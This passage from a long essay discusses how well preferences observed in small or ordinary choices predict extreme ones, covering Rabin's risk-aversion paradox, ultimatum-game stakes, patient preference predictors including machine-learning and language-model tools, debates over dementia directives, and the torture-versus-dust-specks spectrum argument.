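Cox and Sadiraj show by example that such a person can be cautious about small bets and sensible about large ones. In one example, utility follows the square root of 200 + y for a gain or loss y of up to $100, then one straight line for larger gains and another for larger losses. This person refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. But beyond $100, each dollar lost counts about 1.7 times as much as each dollar gained, however large the bet, so she would accept an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $1,700.

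Cox and Sadiraj point out a drawback of this model. It implies that people put the same amount into risky investments whether they are rich or poor, which seems implausible. They note that prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative to expected utility, has the same implication. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion) and distort probabilities. To let wealth matter, Cox and Sadiraj propose a third model in which initial wealth and income enter the utility function separately. A dollar someone already owns then need not count the same as a dollar they win, so Rabin's argument still does not apply.

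Their reply rebuts the claim that Rabin refuted expected utility theory as a whole. But it gives up one attraction of the wealth model, that the same final bank balance always has the same value. If utility comes from gains and losses, the value of ending up with $50,000 depends on how much the person started with, and perhaps on how the offer was described.

### Why people refuse the bet

Rabin assumed that people would refuse small favourable bets at many levels of wealth. Cox and colleagues tested this assumption in 2013, in experiments that Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise. Cox's team offered 41 German students a choice between a fixed sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. The fixed sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and an arrangement with a casino gave the students a small chance of playing for real money. At six levels across this range, most of the students preferred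 the fixed sum. Two groups of Indian students made similar choices in rupees.

These refusals contradict the wealth model but don't show why people refuse. One possible reason is that people distort the odds. Someone who treats an even chance of winning as if it were less than 10/21, or about 48%, will refuse to risk losing $10 to win $11, even if every dollar is worth the same to her.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from loss aversion in an experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam. When they offered the basic bet in euros, 88% refused it. They then adjusted the chance of winning for each student to cancel out that student's distortion of the odds. Assuming that people distort the odds of gains and losses in the same way, the necessary chance averaged 63%, and 74% of the students refused even this better bet. Prospect theory allows the two distortions to differ,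 and with a correction based on that assumption, the chance averaged only 52% and 87% refused. Distorted odds therefore explained almost none of the original refusals. The students' utility for these small amounts was also close to a straight line, so concavity didn't explain the refusals either.

The most direct test presented the same final amounts in two ways. In one version, the students received €11 and could then keep it or take a bet to gain €11 or lose €10. In the other, they received €1 and then chose between €10 for certain and a bet that paid €21 or nothing. Either way, they chose between a certain final amount of €11 and a gamble that left them with €22 or €1, at the same odds. But 78% refused the bet when it could produce a loss, compared with 62% when it could not.

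If only final wealth mattered, the two percentages should have been about the same. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox. It seems well supported as one cause, but a gap of 16 percentage points among 77 students, most of them studying finance, is limited evidence that it is the only one. Many students also refused the version without losses. Bleichrodt and colleagues expected this because people tend to be pessimistic about the odds of winning. They also acknowledge that some students may have treated the certain €10 as their reference point.

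### Is the fault in the data, the model or the extrapolation?

The data on small bets are fairly good, although nobody has watched one person keep refusing the same bet as she gets richer. Researchers infer this from the refusals of people at different levels of wealth. The extrapolation to large bets is also mathematically valid. The main error is in the model, which attributes the refusals to each extra dollar being worth less as a person gets richer.

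But an economist who had seen only the $10 bet could not have known this. Suppose a second model gives each dollar lost twice the weight of a dollar gained. Both models correctly predict that she will refuse to risk $10 for $11. If she could lose $1,000, the second model predicts that she will take the bet for any prize above $2,000, while the wealth model predicts that she will refuse it whatever the prize. Offering her a bet over a larger sum, like offering the smoker the pill, could show which model predicts better.

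The second model's success at $1,000 would not make it reliable at every scale. Rotterdam students who risked €10 weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains, but that is poor evidence about a family that could lose its house. For that family, the diminishing value of extra wealth probably matters a great deal. This concavity may explain most of the decision to buy fire insurance but almost nothing about a small bet. If so, an economist who fitted a single curve to both would get at least one wrong.

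### Should an adviser copy the refusals?

Even if a model predicts all these refusals correctly, it is unclear whether someone acting for the person should refuse the same bets.

Samuelson gave an older example of this difficulty in 1963. A man refuses an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. If he would refuse it at any level of wealth, expected utility theory implies that he should also refuse to play it 100 times in a row. But the series would gain him $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall, so he might well want to play it. A broker who copied his refusals would turn down each bet as it arrived. She would correctly predict his answer to each one, but he would miss a series he might have wanted.

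Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude, as many economists would when giving advice, that people should be nearly neutral towards risk when the stakes are small. They report wide but not universal agreement that it is irrational for choices to depend on the reference point a description suggests. On this view, the broker should accept the bets and treat the man's refusals as mistakes.

I would be less confident if he suffered from each loss. Perhaps he broods for a week whenever he loses $100 and hardly notices when he wins $200. His misery is then a consequence of the bet, and a broker who ignored it would leave out part of what he cares about. He would refuse the same bets whether he had good reason to dread a loss or just failed to consider the series as a whole, so the broker needs other evidence, such as how the man feels after a loss and what he says when he sees the combined odds.

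### Unfair offers worth a year's wages

Larger stakes can also change what people do when money competes with something else they value. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

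There are good reasons to expect this to change when the sum is large. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2017) describes the economist Lester Telser's argument that the money a responder gives up is the price of insisting on fairness. Rabin proposed a related model in 1993, in which the satisfaction of retaliating against unkindness has an upper limit but the value of money does not. For example, if rejecting an unfair offer is worth at most 100 rupees to a villager, he may reject 20 rupees out of 200 but will accept 2,000 out of 20,000.

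Most early ultimatum game experiments found no effect from raising the stakes. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that when Colin Camerer raised them from $12 to $120 in 1990, the average offer went from 39% to 38%. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) ran the game in Indonesia, where she could afford stakes of three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders seemed just as willing to reject a given percentage offer as they were at low stakes.

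Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that these experiments had too few low offers to reveal a difference. If proposers offer about 40% and responders accept it at any stakes, the results show little about how responders would respond to an offer of 10%. Andersen and colleagues therefore worded the game to encourage low offers. They ran it in Indian villages at four stake levels, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, equivalent to 1.6 to 1,600 hours of work.

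*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a blog outline of the experiment, reports that at the two highest levels, responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was worth about a month's income and one offer out of 24 when it was worth about a year's income. Rejections fell even though proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, which should have made rejection more likely. Andersen and colleagues also found that responders were less likely to reject the same percentage at high stakes.

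With only 24 games at the highest level, the exact rejection rate is uncertain. Even if responders would reject 15% of such offers in the long run, about one in ten sets of 24 games would have at most one rejection. But the direction of the change is clear, and a researcher who had stopped at stakes of a month's income could easily have missed it. She would have seen plenty of rejections and might have concluded that people punish unfairness whatever it costs them.

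*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, a later meta-analysis by Rotella, Larney and Barclay, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that stakes had little or no effect on what proposers offered in the ultimatum game. The Indian result is mainly about what responders rejected, so both findings can be true. A proposer who fears losing a large sum may keep making generous offers even if the responder would have accepted less.

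The villager may care about fairness as much as before and have accepted because he was unwilling to give up several weeks' wages for it. Suppose an official has to divide a large compensation payment between him and a neighbour. If she infers from the game that he is content with a tenth, she may give him a tenth. But in the game he could get a fairer result only by leaving both players with nothing, whereas the official can divide the money equally without losing any of it. His choice between a small share and nothing is therefore weak evidence about which division he would prefer.

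### New people and new lotteries

Economists built the models in these cases from a theory of how people choose. An alternative is to have an algorithm find patterns in a large set of choices. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by training each on data from some groups of people and testing it on others.

Andrews and colleagues tested expected utility theory and prospect theory against two flexible algorithms at predicting certainty equivalents. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sum she considers exactly as good as playing it. If she is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100, her certainty equivalent for that toss is $40. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar cases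 in the data.

Their main measure allows for the fact that some groups are harder to predict than others:

normalised transfer error = error of the model trained on other groups ÷ smallest error of any tested method fitted to the new group itself.

Suppose a model trained on other people has an average error of 30 on a new group, and the best method fitted directly to that group has an error of 20. The normalised error is 30/20, or 1.5. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted the new group as accurately as the best method fitted to it.

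Andrews and colleagues repeated this with many different splits of the groups into training and test sets to see how much the results varied. When they trained and tested on the same group, the algorithms predicted slightly better than the economic models for most groups. On new groups, the middle 90% of normalised errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods could predict almost as well as possible, but the forest's bad results were much worse than prospect theory's.

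These ranges also serve as forecasts. If a new group comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its error has at least an 81% chance of falling inside the range. The guarantee is lower than 90% because the researchers estimate the range from a limited number of groups.

The flexible algorithms had difficulty mainly with unfamiliar lotteries, not unfamiliar people. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the ranges for all the methods were nearly identical. One likely reason for the difficulty with unfamiliar lotteries is that a standard random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data. If the largest certainty equivalent in those data is $100, it can never predict $500, even for a lottery that pays at least $1,000.

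Prospect theory can produce an answer for a lottery of any size because it applies a formula to the amounts, but this helps only if the formula remains roughly right. The wealth model also gives an answer for every bet, including the prediction that someone would refuse to risk $1,000 for a billion. The comparison between groups therefore supports using economic theory to predict choices over somewhat unfamiliar lotteries, but not over sums far larger than any the participants faced. The 81% guarantee depends on new groups resembling a random draw from the same source. Andrews and colleagues offer a modified method for cases where the source changes, but it requires an analyst to judge how different the new source could be.

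Even a perfect score would not solve the broker's problem, because the score depends only on how closely a model matches the certainty equivalents people give, regardless of why they give them. Some of the Rotterdam students must have changed their answer between the two versions of the bet, and a model that predicted both answers would not show which one to follow.

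## Can we predict what people want in grave illness?

Grave illness can be extreme in every way described so far. The stakes are life and death, the outcome may be a condition the patient has never experienced, and the illness may change the patient. Many patients lose the ability to decide, and doctors then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient named in advance.

In the United States, surrogates are meant to use substituted judgment, which means choosing the treatment the patient would have chosen if able to decide. Suppose a man in a coma needs dialysis. His daughter may think dialysis is worthwhile, but if she believes he would have refused it, she should refuse it for him. Under the main alternative standard, best interests, she would ask what would be best for him. Some patients leave an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for such a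 situation, but many never write one, and no directive covers every case.

### How well do relatives predict patients' answers?

Surrogates correctly predicted 68% of patients' treatment preferences, according to *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers.

The patients in these studies could still speak for themselves. Researchers described an imaginary situation, asked each patient what treatment they would want, and separately asked the patient's surrogate to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes one scenario. The patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and will probably not wake up. Should doctors try to restart the patient's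 heart if it stops?

The 68% measures how well surrogates predict what people say in advance about a hypothetical illness, since nobody can ask a comatose patient what he wants now. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and absorbing difficult medical facts.

An accuracy figure also means little unless we know how much the patients' answers differed. In the first scenario of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a stroke patient could have either a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

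A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the first scenario, 195 patients and 195 surrogates said yes, so chance would produce agreement in about 95.1% of pairs. Observed agreement was 96%, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the fourth scenario, which offered a place in a clinical trial, patients were more evenly divided. Kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

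*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites an earlier review in which surrogates predicted more accurately when the scenarios were more extreme. Surrogates may know their relatives' wishes best when the stakes are highest, but people may also agree with one another more about the most extreme conditions. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a surrogate could predict most of those answers without knowing anything about the individual patient.

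Families have good reasons to talk about these decisions, but the 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, or if the patient had chosen them personally. Two studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found otherwise. In one, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes earlier were more accurate. In the other, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem mainly to reduce the number of surrogates who answer "I don't know".

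### Predictors built from other people's answers

If relatives predict so poorly, a rule based on strangers' answers might do just as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one that considers only the patient's prognosis. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. Some scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers took the rule to predict refusal if the prognosis was described in negative terms and acceptance if in positive terms.

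The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, so on average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that treats everyone alike. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would want a treatment.

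Georg Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a representative survey of older people. The task was to predict whether each participant would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One version of the model used demographics, another added information that hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

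The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across the test groups. The standard deviation does not reflect the larger uncertainty about patients in other countries or treatments other than CPR.

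All three versions predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did. In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, the hosts of the medical podcast Code & Cure put the partners' accuracy at about 58%. They say that about 800 participants had a partner in the study, and that many partners said they did not know. If the comparison counts those answers as errors, it partly measures how willing partners were to guess. The answer counted as correct was again what participants said about an imagined emergency, not a choice they made while ill.

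Language models reach similar accuracy from a small sample of someone's choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to some questions about hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict the rest. It was right 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%). In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might do better. An earlier test by the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients, with data derived from real people's choices in an experiment on cancer care.

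No hospital had successfully adopted any such predictor by late 2025, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025). The paper attributes this to the predictors' design, which applies a few general preferences to every clinical setting and doesn't account for how a decision can change over the days after a severe brain injury. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but the other five would not use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

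### Would a personalised predictor add anything?

Critics of population-based predictors object even to accurate ones. If a computer recommends withholding antibiotics from a man because most men of his age and education would refuse them, the recommendation is not based on his own values. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed a separate predictor for each patient, called a P4, which would be a language model with extra training on material specific to that person, such as past treatment decisions.

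The proposal was purely theoretical, and an early test of a related idea was small. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train an AI agent as their own medical proxy, and found 86.7% agreement between the participants and the agent. With so few participants, one unusual person could move that figure by almost seven percentage points. The result also doesn't show that personalised predictors are better than Starke's model, because the two tests used different people and questions.

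Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors fail whatever a patient's records contain. Such a predictor is meant to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values. If a woman once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read the message and don't need a model to imitate her. They can also see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which the model's training discards.

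If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her style, by filling the gap with patterns from other people. In Marchegiani's example, the model might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. Even if that prediction were right, it would rest on the same kind of evidence that a population-based predictor uses, while looking more personal. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would decide what the passages meant.

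In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accepted two months before Marchegiani's article, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the P4 against earlier critics. They concede that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question, but point out that people do too. They therefore want researchers to build a P4 and compare it with relatives. As evidence that it could work, they cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani, replying to an earlier use of this study, objects that the model was given the interview directly, whereas a P4 would have to learn years of records through training. This is a good objection to a P4 trained that way, but a model that read the records directly would avoid it.

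Earp and colleagues also cite the early success of Starke's model, but that seems weaker support. The model was trained on survey answers, not on anyone's letters or messages, and according to Code & Cure, facts such as age and sex predicted people's choices better than their values did. Its success is a better argument for population-based predictors than for personalised ones.

Marchegiani's argument is most convincing when the records contain either a clear statement or nothing useful. Many patients' records will fall somewhere in between. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators but have written often about her faith, her fear of dependence and the years she spent nursing her mother. Marchegiani counts such material as relevant, so her search tool would find it. Someone would still have to work out what it implied about a ventilator, and relatives often predict patients' wishes badly.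 A model might do this better, in which case there would be a need for it. Researchers could test this by giving the same passages to relatives and to a model. Her other warning would still apply, because a patient's family could easily mistake a model's fluent guess for something the patient believed.

Any such test needs a correct answer to score against, and Earp and colleagues explain why one is hard to find. The patient can't answer now, may have left no record, and may die if treatment stops. Even patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before. Earp and colleagues propose comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again after they recover. But if the two answers differ, the researcher has to choose which one counts as correct.

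### Do people change their minds when they are ill?

Wishes about treatment are fairly stable on average. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, reviewed studies that had asked the same people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients generally had more stable preferences than older people without serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. The nine studies that examined changes in health showed no consistent link between those changes and changes in preference.

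A stability of 70% still limits how accurate predictions can be. If 30% of patients change their answer to a yes-or-no question between a survey and an illness, a surrogate who predicted every survey answer correctly would get 30% of the answers during the illness wrong. That is close to the error rate in the 2006 review.

Comparisons between sick and healthy people show larger differences. In 1990 Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked whether people would accept intensive chemotherapy for three extra months of life. Among cancer patients, 42% said yes, compared with 10% of people without cancer. The diagnosis may have changed the patients' minds, but people who go to a cancer clinic may also be more willing than others to have treatment. The researchers did not ask the same people before and after they became ill.

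Healthy people also tend to underestimate how well people live with illness or disability. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly in daily life. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Those 65 were a minority of the people invited, so the true proportion who are unhappy could be higher.

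Not every patient comes to accept a serious condition. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, a permanent feeding tube or dependence on others' care as bad as death or worse. The study didn't compare patients' answers before and after they developed these conditions, so it doesn't show whether living with the conditions would have changed their answers.

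People who have experienced the same condition can also disagree about how good life with it is. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Both groups knew what it was like, so ignorance can't explain the whole difference. Perhaps the current patients had adapted, or the former patients remembered the experience as worse than it was.

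### Which preference should count?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that some earlier wishes should prevail over later ones. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed painting, peanut butter sandwiches and mystery novels, though she seemed to open the novels at random. Suppose that before her illness she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics could cure. Should her doctors treat her?

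Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels (enjoying a sandwich, avoiding pain), from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole (raising children well, staying independent). Margo can no longer form views about her life as a whole, but Dworkin thinks she still has an interest in her life going as she had wanted. He also holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wish to keep living does not cancel the decision she made when she had it. On this view, her doctors have strong reason to withhold the antibiotics.

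The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people think of their lives as a story with a fitting end, since many take life as it comes. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and imagine it as constant misery. A patient who can still decide can change her mind as she learns what an illness is like, but a directive holds Margo to the decision she made before she knew. Dresser also questions why the earlier Margo should decide for the later one if dementia has broken most of the psychological connections between them. Margo now enjoys her life, and she may gain nothing from having her former ideals honoured.

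The evidence about adaptation gives Dresser some support. If healthy people wrongly expect dialysis patients to be miserable, they may make the same mistake about dementia. Dialysis patients can describe their own lives, though, so the comparison is imperfect.

Whether to treat Margo depends a lot on why she refused. If she wrote that she would be miserable, her evident happiness is a good reason to treat her. But if she wrote that she did not want to spend the end of her life in that condition even if she was happy, her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken. A model that recorded only the refusal would make the same prediction in both cases. Marchegiani's search tool could help because it would show the family her reasons as well as her decision.

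Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences that patients had when they were last able to decide for themselves. That is a reasonable aim for someone who is unconscious and has no present preferences. For Margo, it gives priority to her earlier self, which Dresser disputes. Even if a P4 had perfect predictive validity and could predict everything Margo would have said before her illness, its preferential validity would remain in dispute because those predictions don't settle what is valuable for her now.

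The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty, which affects people who are still healthy. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that nobody can know the value of some experiences beforehand. These experiences teach people something they couldn't learn any other way, and they change what people want. One of her examples is having a first child. A childless woman can't accurately imagine what loving her own child would be like, and becoming a parent may change her priorities. She doesn't know what value to use when calculating the expected utility of having a child. It is also unclear whether that value should reflect her current preferences or the ones she would have as a parent.

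Paul accepts that a woman deciding whether to have a child can get useful evidence by asking parents, just as a person who fears dialysis can by looking at the moods of dialysis patients. But Paul denies that this evidence is enough, because the average parent's happiness does not show what being a parent would be like for this woman. Critics of population-based predictors make a similar complaint when a computer is used to decide for one man based on what other men want.

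Paul suggests that people facing such choices can decide by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This may suit a prospective parent but helps much less with dementia, because the illness may take away the ability to reflect on the discovery. A healthy person deciding about future treatment may still know that years of care would use up the money she wants to leave her children, and that they would be distressed if she no longer recognised them. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, she can estimate how dementia would affect other things she values, but she has to guess what value the experience itself would have for her.

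## Do judgments about ordinary moral cases settle extreme ones?

A person who has to guess the value of something she has never experienced can fall back on her moral principles. She is sure that it is good to visit a sick friend and wrong to steal from a beggar, but several different principles explain these judgments equally well, so she can't use these judgments alone to choose which principle to apply to stranger cases.

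The essayist Scott Alexander argues that people's moral views agree on everyday matters but diverge wildly beyond them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Utilitarians (who want as much happiness as possible), religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn theft. They formed their principles by considering the same everyday cases, and would have rejected any principle that got those cases wrong. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with animals in drugged bliss, while a believer might have everyone sing hymns forever.

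### Three measures of a good life

The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose a woman plays the cello in an amateur orchestra, and a friend who wants to help her considers three theories of what makes her life go well: how much pleasure she has, how many of her desires come true, and how much she achieves. Here are some invented scores for a typical Saturday and for three much stranger offers:

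| Option | Pleasure | Desires satisfied | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the rehearsal | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Watch television | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Spend 50 years in bed on a drug that causes bliss | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Spend 50 years in a coma while nearly all her wishes for the world come true | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Spend 50 lonely, unhappy years writing great music | −200 | 50 | 1,000 |

The friend could combine the columns by giving each a weight:

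score = a × pleasure + b × desires + c × achievement.

On Saturday, the rehearsal ranks highest whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. A year of her choices on such Saturdays would therefore fit equally well with a model in which she cares only about pleasure and one in which she cares only about achievement. But the first model ranks the drug highest, the second ranks the music highest, and a model that counts only her desires ranks the coma highest.

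Her ordinary life probably includes some conflicts too, such as evenings when she practises scales although television would be more fun. Those evenings show roughly how much pleasure she will give up for a little progress. Like $10 bets, they are weak evidence about what she would do if the stakes were a hundred times larger.

Even when two measures are strongly correlated, the person who scores highest on one may not score highest on the other. Alexander's example is that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and both kinds of strength follow a bell curve. Someone whose arm strength is 4 standard deviations above average can be expected to have a grip about 3.6 standard deviations above average, so someone else probably has a stronger grip.

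Alexander thinks different measures of happiness roughly agree in ordinary cases but diverge at the extremes. By his account, Scandinavians come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and people in African countries are the most likely to find their lives meaningful. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that emotion and meaning conflict at every level, because the most meaningful lives are spent fighting hardship for an important goal. That seems too strong, since a cellist's rehearsal can provide both. But if emotion and meaning often conflict in ordinary lives, everyday cases reveal more about people's priorities than Alexander suggests.

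Alexander doubts that the comparison with strength goes far enough. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a universe of drugged animals would appall the believer, not just fall short of her ideal. He instead compares moral principles to train lines that share a stretch of track and then go in opposite directions. Someone who has judged only ordinary cases can't tell which principle she is following, just as a passenger on the shared stretch can't tell which line she is on. And if her morality combines all the principles, she will dislike the result of following any one of them into extreme cases.

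He adds that this is a problem only for people who think morality depends on what we mean by it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our concepts can try to find them. Carlsmith asks whether people would agree after enough reflection, and finds that those who expect this have not defended it. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, have similar backgrounds and habits of thought. Yet with unlimited power, the first group would aim for universal bliss and the second for a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith still expects that many people would create a fairly good future, and he doesn't conclude that human values are hopelessly opposed.

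### Torture or dust specks

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, which they would barely notice and blink away. The question applies the everyday principle that more harm is worse than less far beyond the cases where people ordinarily use it.

The arrows denote repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with that many threes in it. A tower of four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

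If harms add up, and each speck is even slightly bad, the specks are together worse than the torture. Many people still feel sure that the torture is worse. One reason they could give is that nobody who gets a speck suffers more than that, so nobody experiences the total harm.

Another possible answer is that a person doesn't need a preference about this. Her brain has limited capacity, so it makes sense for her preferences to be simple enough to apply quickly and to work well in the situations she might plausibly face. Evolution and a few decades of experience have adapted them to those situations. If she consults them about 3↑↑↑3 specks, she may get an answer, but its margin of error will be far larger than the answer. Perfect preferences wouldn't have this defect, but correcting it wouldn't improve any decision she will really make.

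This assumes that decision theory summarizes what people prefer. If it were more like logic, with a right answer to every question, she would have a reason to look for the answer even in a case that will never arise. But anyone who claims that decision theory is like logic has to defend that claim, and the strangeness of the question doesn't support it.

### A chain of easier comparisons

The spectrum argument is harder to dismiss because it begins with a comparison that seems easy. Suppose one person faces 50 years of torture. Someone could prevent it, but a million other people would then suffer 50 years of very slightly milder torture. That would clearly be worse. It would be worse again to spare those million people if a million times as many had to suffer something milder still. The argument repeats this step until the pain has shrunk to a speck of dust:

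| Outcome | Harm to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 50 years of torture | 1 |
| A₁ | 50 years of slightly milder torture | 1 million |
| A₂ | Slightly milder again | 1 trillion |
| … | … | … |
| A₁₀₀₀ | A speck of dust in the eye | 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

Each outcome seems worse than the one above it. The argument then relies on transitivity to link the steps:

A₁ is worse than A₀, A₂ is worse than A₁, …, A₁₀₀₀ is worse than A₉₉₉,

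and therefore A₁₀₀₀ is worse than A₀.

So the specks in A₁₀₀₀ are worse than the torture. More specks are worse than fewer, and 3↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, so the 3↑↑↑3 specks in Yudkowsky's question are also worse than the torture. Anyone who disagrees has to reject either one of the thousand steps or transitivity.

### Accepting that the specks are worse

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that enough mild headaches could be worse than one person's death. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think it reasonable to keep a higher one for convenience. They already seem to believe that small benefits to many people can outweigh a few deaths.

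One could reply that each driver accepts a tiny risk for her own convenience, whereas the torture victim gets nothing in return. The EPA similarly distinguishes small risks from certain deaths. But an official who sets a speed limit for 50 million drivers can be almost certain that some of them will die because of it, even if she can't know which ones. The example therefore gives Norcross some support at the scale of a country, but much less for torture and specks, where the harms and the numbers are far more extreme.

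### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels think we should consider giving up transitivity instead. Every step in the chain could then be right, and the torture could still be worse than the specks. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin explains that what matters when we compare two outcomes may depend on which two we compare. The number of victims matters most when two pains are nearly equal, but it may not count at all when we compare torture with a speck, because the difference in severity matters so much.

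Temkin also describes a chain within a single, extremely long life, from years of torture to extra mosquito bites. One person suffers all the bites, so the objection that nobody experiences the total doesn't apply.

His explanation fits how many people react, but it has serious drawbacks. No utility function could represent such a ranking, because numbers can't fall at every step and end up higher than they started. The ranking may also be useless to someone choosing among all 1,001 outcomes, because whichever one she picked, another would be better.

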